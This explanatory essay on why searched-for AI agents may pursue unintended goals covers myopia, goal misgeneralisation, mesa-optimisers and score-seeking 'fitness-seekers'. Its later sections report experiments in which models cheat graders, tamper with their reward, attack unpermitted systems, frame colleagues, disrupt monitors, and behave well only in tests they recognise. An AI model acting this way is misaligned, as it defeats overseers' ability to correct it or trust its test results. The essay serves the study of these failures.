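An agent's goal can extend beyond either kind of episode. If developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward. Similarly, human evolution could not select for anything that happens a trillion years from now, yet some people care what happens then.

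This gap matters for Ofer's scheme because of Demski's second step. Suppose one trading agent's goal is the highest profit today and another's is the highest profit over all time. If nothing carries over from one episode to the next, both will earn as much as they can today. They tie on *F*, just as the robot that sorted boxes by weight tied with the one that sorted them by colour. Resetting between episodes removes any reward for long-term planning, but also any penalty for having a long-term goal. On a live market, where today's trades affect next month, the two agents would behave differently.

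A search might find a short-sighted agent or one with a long-term goal, and it is uncertain which. Carlsmith gives one reason to expect a long-term goal, which is that goals don't have time limits by default. An agent with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may just want it solved, with no deadline. A commenter on *Partial Agency* made the related point that a far-sighted agent may be simpler than a short-sighted one and can look short-sighted during training. Demski answered that if training selects against manipulation, agents that manipulate will eventually lose, however simple they are. But a search over fully separate tasks does not select against long-term goals.

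On the other hand, an agent that acts on a long-term goal may spend effort on it that the search would have rewarded if spent on the task. In Carlsmith's example, an agent uses its five minutes to write to the world asking somebody to solve the problem within a century, which would score nothing. The search selects more strongly for agents that don't look beyond the episode when the proxy task offers more chances to waste effort this way.

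Developers can create such chances deliberately. They could link two episodes, let the agent give up coins in the first for many more in the second, and penalise agents that accept. The score should cover only the first episode, and another candidate should play the second. Otherwise the test would reward the sacrifice it was meant to discourage. Carlsmith expects this to work best before an agent understands that it is in training. After that, an agent with a long-term goal may decline the offer because the developers would change an agent that accepted.

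Refusing a reward doesn't prove that an agent has a long-term goal, either. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode might still leave the button alone if it expects its predecessor, which ran on the same network, to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, so its total is 0. Something similar happened to the Q-learning agents by accident, but this agent would do it deliberately.

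### When the episode never ends

Even a perfectly episodic agent may plan far ahead on the target task, because it has to treat some period there as its episode. An agent selected on one-day markets might have learned to maximise profit by the time the market closes, or to maximise profit before the task ends. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on every proxy task, but on a target task with no reset, the second covers the entire time the agent operates. Carlsmith notes that an agent may also measure time in its own units, such as simulated steps or clicks, which can correspond to very different lengths of real time outside the simulator.

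Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats whether agents look beyond the episode as a central question about agents that want a high score. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one conversation or one run of a program. An agent rewarded after a short task has little time to do anything drastic, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode could have time to seize control of the system that scores it. The owner of a cooling plant might welcome the longer horizon, since worn pumps would then lower the agent's score, but would also have to rule out many more ways of raising it.

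*Fitness-Seekers* also describes agents that will give up reward to keep their influence over later behaviour. A search that ranks candidates by reward alone would tend to drop them. They are more likely to survive if developers also reject agents that grab reward too openly, since an agent that waits will pass that check.

New goals may also appear after the search ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that an ambitious goal might arise by chance or from an unusually ambitious task, and lists persistent memory, shared context and online learning among the ways it could take hold. Any of these would let one task affect the next, so an agent selected only on separate tasks could face linked tasks when it is used.

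### Evidence from language models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in large models: how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's set, the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers a different style. The second copy's set reverses these preferences. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style in 80 percent of its programs, and the second copy uses that same style in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

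They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while comparisons between authorities other than the grader changed much less. Separately, a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

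This shows a growing concern with the score, but not how far ahead the model looks. A model might want the score for its own sake, in which case it may not care what happens after the episode. Or it might want the score because a high-scoring model survives training and can pursue something else later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by the same team, says that the team's results fit both explanations and that the first probably describes current models better. It proposes distinguishing them by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that wants only the score should behave the same whether or not it believes the grader has that power.

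Some developers would rather train for myopia than test for it afterwards. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviews Lindner about MONA, a method that trains each action on a person's judgement of whether the action is generally good, and leaves out rewards that arrive later. The person can look ahead, but the agent gains nothing from a plan whose early steps the person wouldn't approve. In Demski's notation this is absolute myopia, with approval included in *r*ₙ. MONA suits the cooling plant, where an engineer can tell that running the pumps at full power is a bad idea. It is less promising in trading, because an overseer who could tell which trades would pay next month would have little need for the agent.

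## Agents that pass the proxy tasks and pursue another goal

The fourth premise is that the winner will pursue its designers' goal on the target task. An agent can plan as far ahead as its owner wants and still pursue the wrong goal. Proxy scores are only indirect evidence for this premise, because they measure results, and agents with different goals can achieve the same results.

Suppose a hospital robot has learned in a simulator to fetch medicine from the pharmacy. In the real hospital, it might fall over on a smooth floor, which is a failure of capability. Or it might walk skilfully past people and trolleys to the room where the simulator had the pharmacy, even though the real pharmacy is elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting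 but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. They suggest that this may be the more dangerous failure, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

By their definition, an agent that misgeneralises its goal earns a low reward on the new task, so the third premise is false as well. The trading agent that raises its balance by placing and cancelling orders earns a high reward, but its designers chose the wrong reward. Researchers call this *reward misspecification* rather than goal misgeneralisation.

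### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where running right always leads to the coin, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.1 percent of levels. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done 3.6 points better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept running right.

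Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and that doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for it wherever it was.

Agents in both experiments received rewards at each attempt during training. A search that compares only total scores could easily miss the effect of such a small share of varied levels. Suppose a coin-seeking agent succeeds on 95 percent of all levels, while an agent that runs right succeeds on 95 percent of ordinary levels and 55 percent of those with a moved coin. If 2 percent of levels have a moved coin, the agents' total scores differ by only 0.8 points. Each agent would have to play about 6,000 levels for that difference to be twice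 its standard error. If the developers scored the moved-coin levels separately, about ten of those levels per agent would be enough.

Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They first kept the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

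Developers also have to think of the right thing to vary. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether the colour or the shape mattered. In a third game, an agent collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect surplus keys before opening the last chest.

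Looking inside an agent may not settle what its goal is. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another, the *critic*, that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin, which might suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

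### Agents that search for plans

An agent that runs to the right may be following a simple habit, which limits the damage it can do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about agents that work out new ways to reach a goal. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans, for ones that score highly by some objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns how a system works, so useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

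Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. A search over agents keeps whatever scores well on its tasks.
2. On varied tasks, an agent that plans may score better than one with fixed habits, so the search may find an agent that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*.
3. The developers specify the fitness metric, but they don't specify the objective inside the agent. The search accepts any objective that leads to high scores on the proxy tasks.
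4. On a new task, the agent plans for its own objective, which may no longer agree with the developers' metric.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training scores equally well. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, an agent that had learned the first objective would go to the doors, while one that had learned the second would go to the extinguishers. Both would plan their routes well. Hubinger and colleagues call making the agent's objective match the metric *inner alignment*. Making the metric match what the designers want is *outer alignment*, which the trading agent's designers failed to achieve.

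The third step is the best supported, since the CoinRun and maze results show directly that several goals can fit the same rewards. The second is harder to establish. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisation, and an agent can misgeneralise its goal without it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an agent that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that this assumption needs more study. Large language models can compare plans before acting, which makes the second step less speculative for them than it was in 2019, but this doesn't show that all the plans serve one fixed objective.

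### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who care about food, love and many other things, and who sometimes choose not to have children. They offer this only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen. Others rely on the analogy more heavily and conclude that an AI selected for one goal should be expected to end up with a very different one.

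That conclusion assumes that evolution held fitness fixed as a target. In biology, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment. Suppose that in a sooty city a dark moth leaves four surviving offspring on average and a pale one leaves three. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths make up 88 percent of the population after seven generations. If the air becomes clean and the figures are reversed, selection favours pale moths instead, though fitness describes both changes. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness, as when plants evolve tall trunks to shade their neighbours and then have less energy left for fruit. A developer who scores every candidate by the same *F* for the whole search selects more consistently than evolution does.

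People still have many of the desires that selection favoured. Most want children, and parents usually take great care of them. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, so choosing to have fewer children is not a recent departure from evolved behaviour. On this view, people balance several evolved desires according to their circumstances. An agent selected for a single purpose might pursue it more consistently than people pursue reproduction.

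Both points have replies. Soot changed which colour helped a moth survive, but survival and reproduction mattered throughout, so it is reasonable to treat them as closer to the real target than any colour. Training can work the same way. A program that learns Go by playing copies of itself may win with a trick until its opponents learn to counter it, but the reward for winning never changes. On the other point, the argument requires only that old desires have different effects in a new environment, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket, not that people acquire new desires.

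The replies support the limited conclusion that a behaviour selected for one purpose may not serve that purpose elsewhere. They don't show that the mismatch will usually be large. CoinRun is better evidence for the limited conclusion, because its reward stayed the same throughout training and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

### Predicting goals from the training history

If developers could predict which goal an agent will learn, they could avoid some of these failures without testing every new situation. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), using agents that saw simple mazes as images. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and most then trained with a second object. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 108 different training histories.

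Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tried 276 pairs, including objects with unfamiliar colours and shapes, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. With one score per object for each agent, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

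An agent's preferences depended on its whole training history. Agents trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Language models also go through many stages of training, so developers who choose good tasks for the last stage can't assume that those tasks alone determine what the model pursues.

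Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, although the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The shapes, colours and networks differed between the studies, so developers have no general rule to rely on.

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates how an agent's preferences change in training without training the agent. It gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's score. If two objects score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the agent reaches the one with score *a* first is

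e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b* + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Each simulated stage of training raises the goal's score to a set level. A table of similarities between features determines how this changes the scores of other objects. The table and two other settings contain 57 numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the behaviour of 298 agents, including some trained with a second object that earned no reward.

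In the fitted model, after training on a red cross, the red cross scores 1.43, a blue cross 0.57, and a red ring −1.34. If the agent has to choose between the blue cross and the red ring, the formula predicts that it will reach the blue cross 58 percent of the time, the red ring 9 percent, and neither 33 percent. The method also explains why shared features limit new learning. If the next goal is a blue cross, its score has to rise only from 0.57 to 1.43, whereas in an untrained agent it would start at −1.19. Training therefore needs to increase the value of blue much less.

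The table gives the average prediction error for training histories not used to fit the method. An error of 0 would be perfect.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Treat all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.207 |
| Use all stages but ignore their order | 0.155 |
| Full method | 0.153 |

The full method did much better than looking only at the last stage, but including the order of the stages hardly helped. For comparison, fitting the value of every feature separately to each agent's observed choices would give an error of 0.125. When Brown and Young fitted the full method only to agents with one stage, it still worked reasonably well on agents with two, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for assuming equal chances. It predicted the preferred object 87.7 percent of the time, again leaving out near-ties, but this figure includes the agents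 used for fitting.

All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and each training history had only one run. A firm would also find the method hard to apply to a trading agent, because it would first have to know which features of a market the agent might pursue. Brown and Young already knew that colour and shape were the features that mattered, and they could watch hundreds of agents choose between them.

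### Agents that aim at the score

Varying the coin's position works because an agent that just runs right loses points when the coin is elsewhere. But an agent that works out how each task is scored, and aims for that score, will do at least as well on every proxy task as one that pursues the designers' goal, however much the tasks vary. More varied tasks may even favour the score-seeking agent, since the same aim works on all of them.

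Redwood Research calls such agents *fitness-seekers*. The term covers several aims that lead to the same behaviour in much of training:

- An agent may want a high reward for the current episode.
- It may want each action to earn as much as possible from then on. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, it behaves like an agent that wants a high reward for the episode. It may be safer, because seizing control of the scoring system would usually take many actions working together.
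- It may want to keep its influence over later behaviour, even at the cost of reward.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why training might produce fitness-seekers. First, if an agent has a single aim that applies to every task, training reinforces that aim on every task. Second, a fitness-seeker needs less reasoning than a *scheming* agent, which seeks a high score only because it serves some other long-term goal. If the agent never uses the step from the score to the long-term goal during training, that step may fade. But training could also produce a mixture of narrower motives that together score just as well, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will appear. It describes its follow-up analysis of the risks as speculation.

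It is also unclear what a fitness-seeker would do when nobody is scoring it. It might behave as though it were still in training, and then a firm could get good work from it for a long time. To find out whether an agent has this motive, Redwood Research suggests an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer an agent control of its own reward inside a sealed system. An agent that cares only about the present reward should accept. But it may not believe the offer, and if developers train agents to refuse, later agents may learn only to distrust such offers.

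Højmark and colleagues found further signs of score-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They asked a version saved late in a training run for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. They also trained o3 to believe either that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task, then gave it tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report. The belief strongly affected whether o3 stayed honest, but it had much less effect on a version saved early in the same run. So a high score on an honesty test may show only that the model expects a reward for honesty.

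### When rewarded cheating spreads

A coding agent that learns to fool a flawed checker might have learned one narrow trick, or to seek a high score by any means. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers had told some models about the possible cheats in the prompt and taught others about them through invented documents.

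Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they used programming problems that an agent could pass in three ways without solving them. In the version with prompts, they described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most settings they tried. In the version with documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

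The team then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour, including whether a model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt a system that monitors it. The table gives the results for several models that had learned to cheat. For the version with prompts, it lists some of the worst cases.

| Model | How it knew about the cheats | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
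|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Learning to cheat only sometimes led to other misbehaviour. In the version with documents, most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than a copy trained on the same problems without the opportunity to cheat. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, because its comparison copy also began to misbehave more. When Golechha and colleagues combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat and then misbehaved significantly less than its comparison model. The documents themselves also increased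 misbehaviour in two of the four models, before any training on the programming problems. Anthropic had not found this effect.

A larger experiment at Anthropic gave a clearer result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to cheating. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in their simulated security exercises. Afterwards, it attacked systems outside the permitted targets to get the answers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward.

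However, the model behaved well in tests where there was no obvious grader, or where misbehaviour would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. This fits an agent that pursues a high reward for the episode, and developers could easily have judged it safe from ordinary tests of its behaviour. The experiment deliberately used flawed environments, so it shows what can happen if developers don't find and fix the flaws, but not how often this happens in normal training.

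### Tests that an agent recognises

Held-out tasks can reveal that an agent pursues the wrong goal only if the agent behaves on them as it would in real use. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in tests and differently in real use. A model that seeks high scores may do this without planning to deceive anyone, because it acts on its best guess about what the current grader rewards.

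Suppose developers run 1,000 held-out tests on an agent and see no misbehaviour. If the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, they can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in at most about 0.3 percent of such situations. Now suppose the agent recognises 99 percent of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about ten tests then measure how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit at the same confidence level rises to about 26 percent. If the agent recognises every test, the results put no limit on the rate, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

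The problem is becoming more relevant as models improve. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. This makes good test results weaker evidence that the model behaves as well outside tests, though it doesn't show that the model behaves worse there. OpenAI had already warned in its September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider it together with the evidence that the model recognises tests.

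Tests can also miss serious problems for other reasons. In its assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

This problem mainly concerns language models and other agents that know something about how people build and evaluate AI. A small network evolved to play Atari, for example, has no concept of a test. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests and files from earlier users. This works well for ordinary tasks, which are common in records of past use. But opportunities to copy a password or rewrite the scoring program are rare in those records, so developers usually have to invent them, which makes the test easier to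 recognise.
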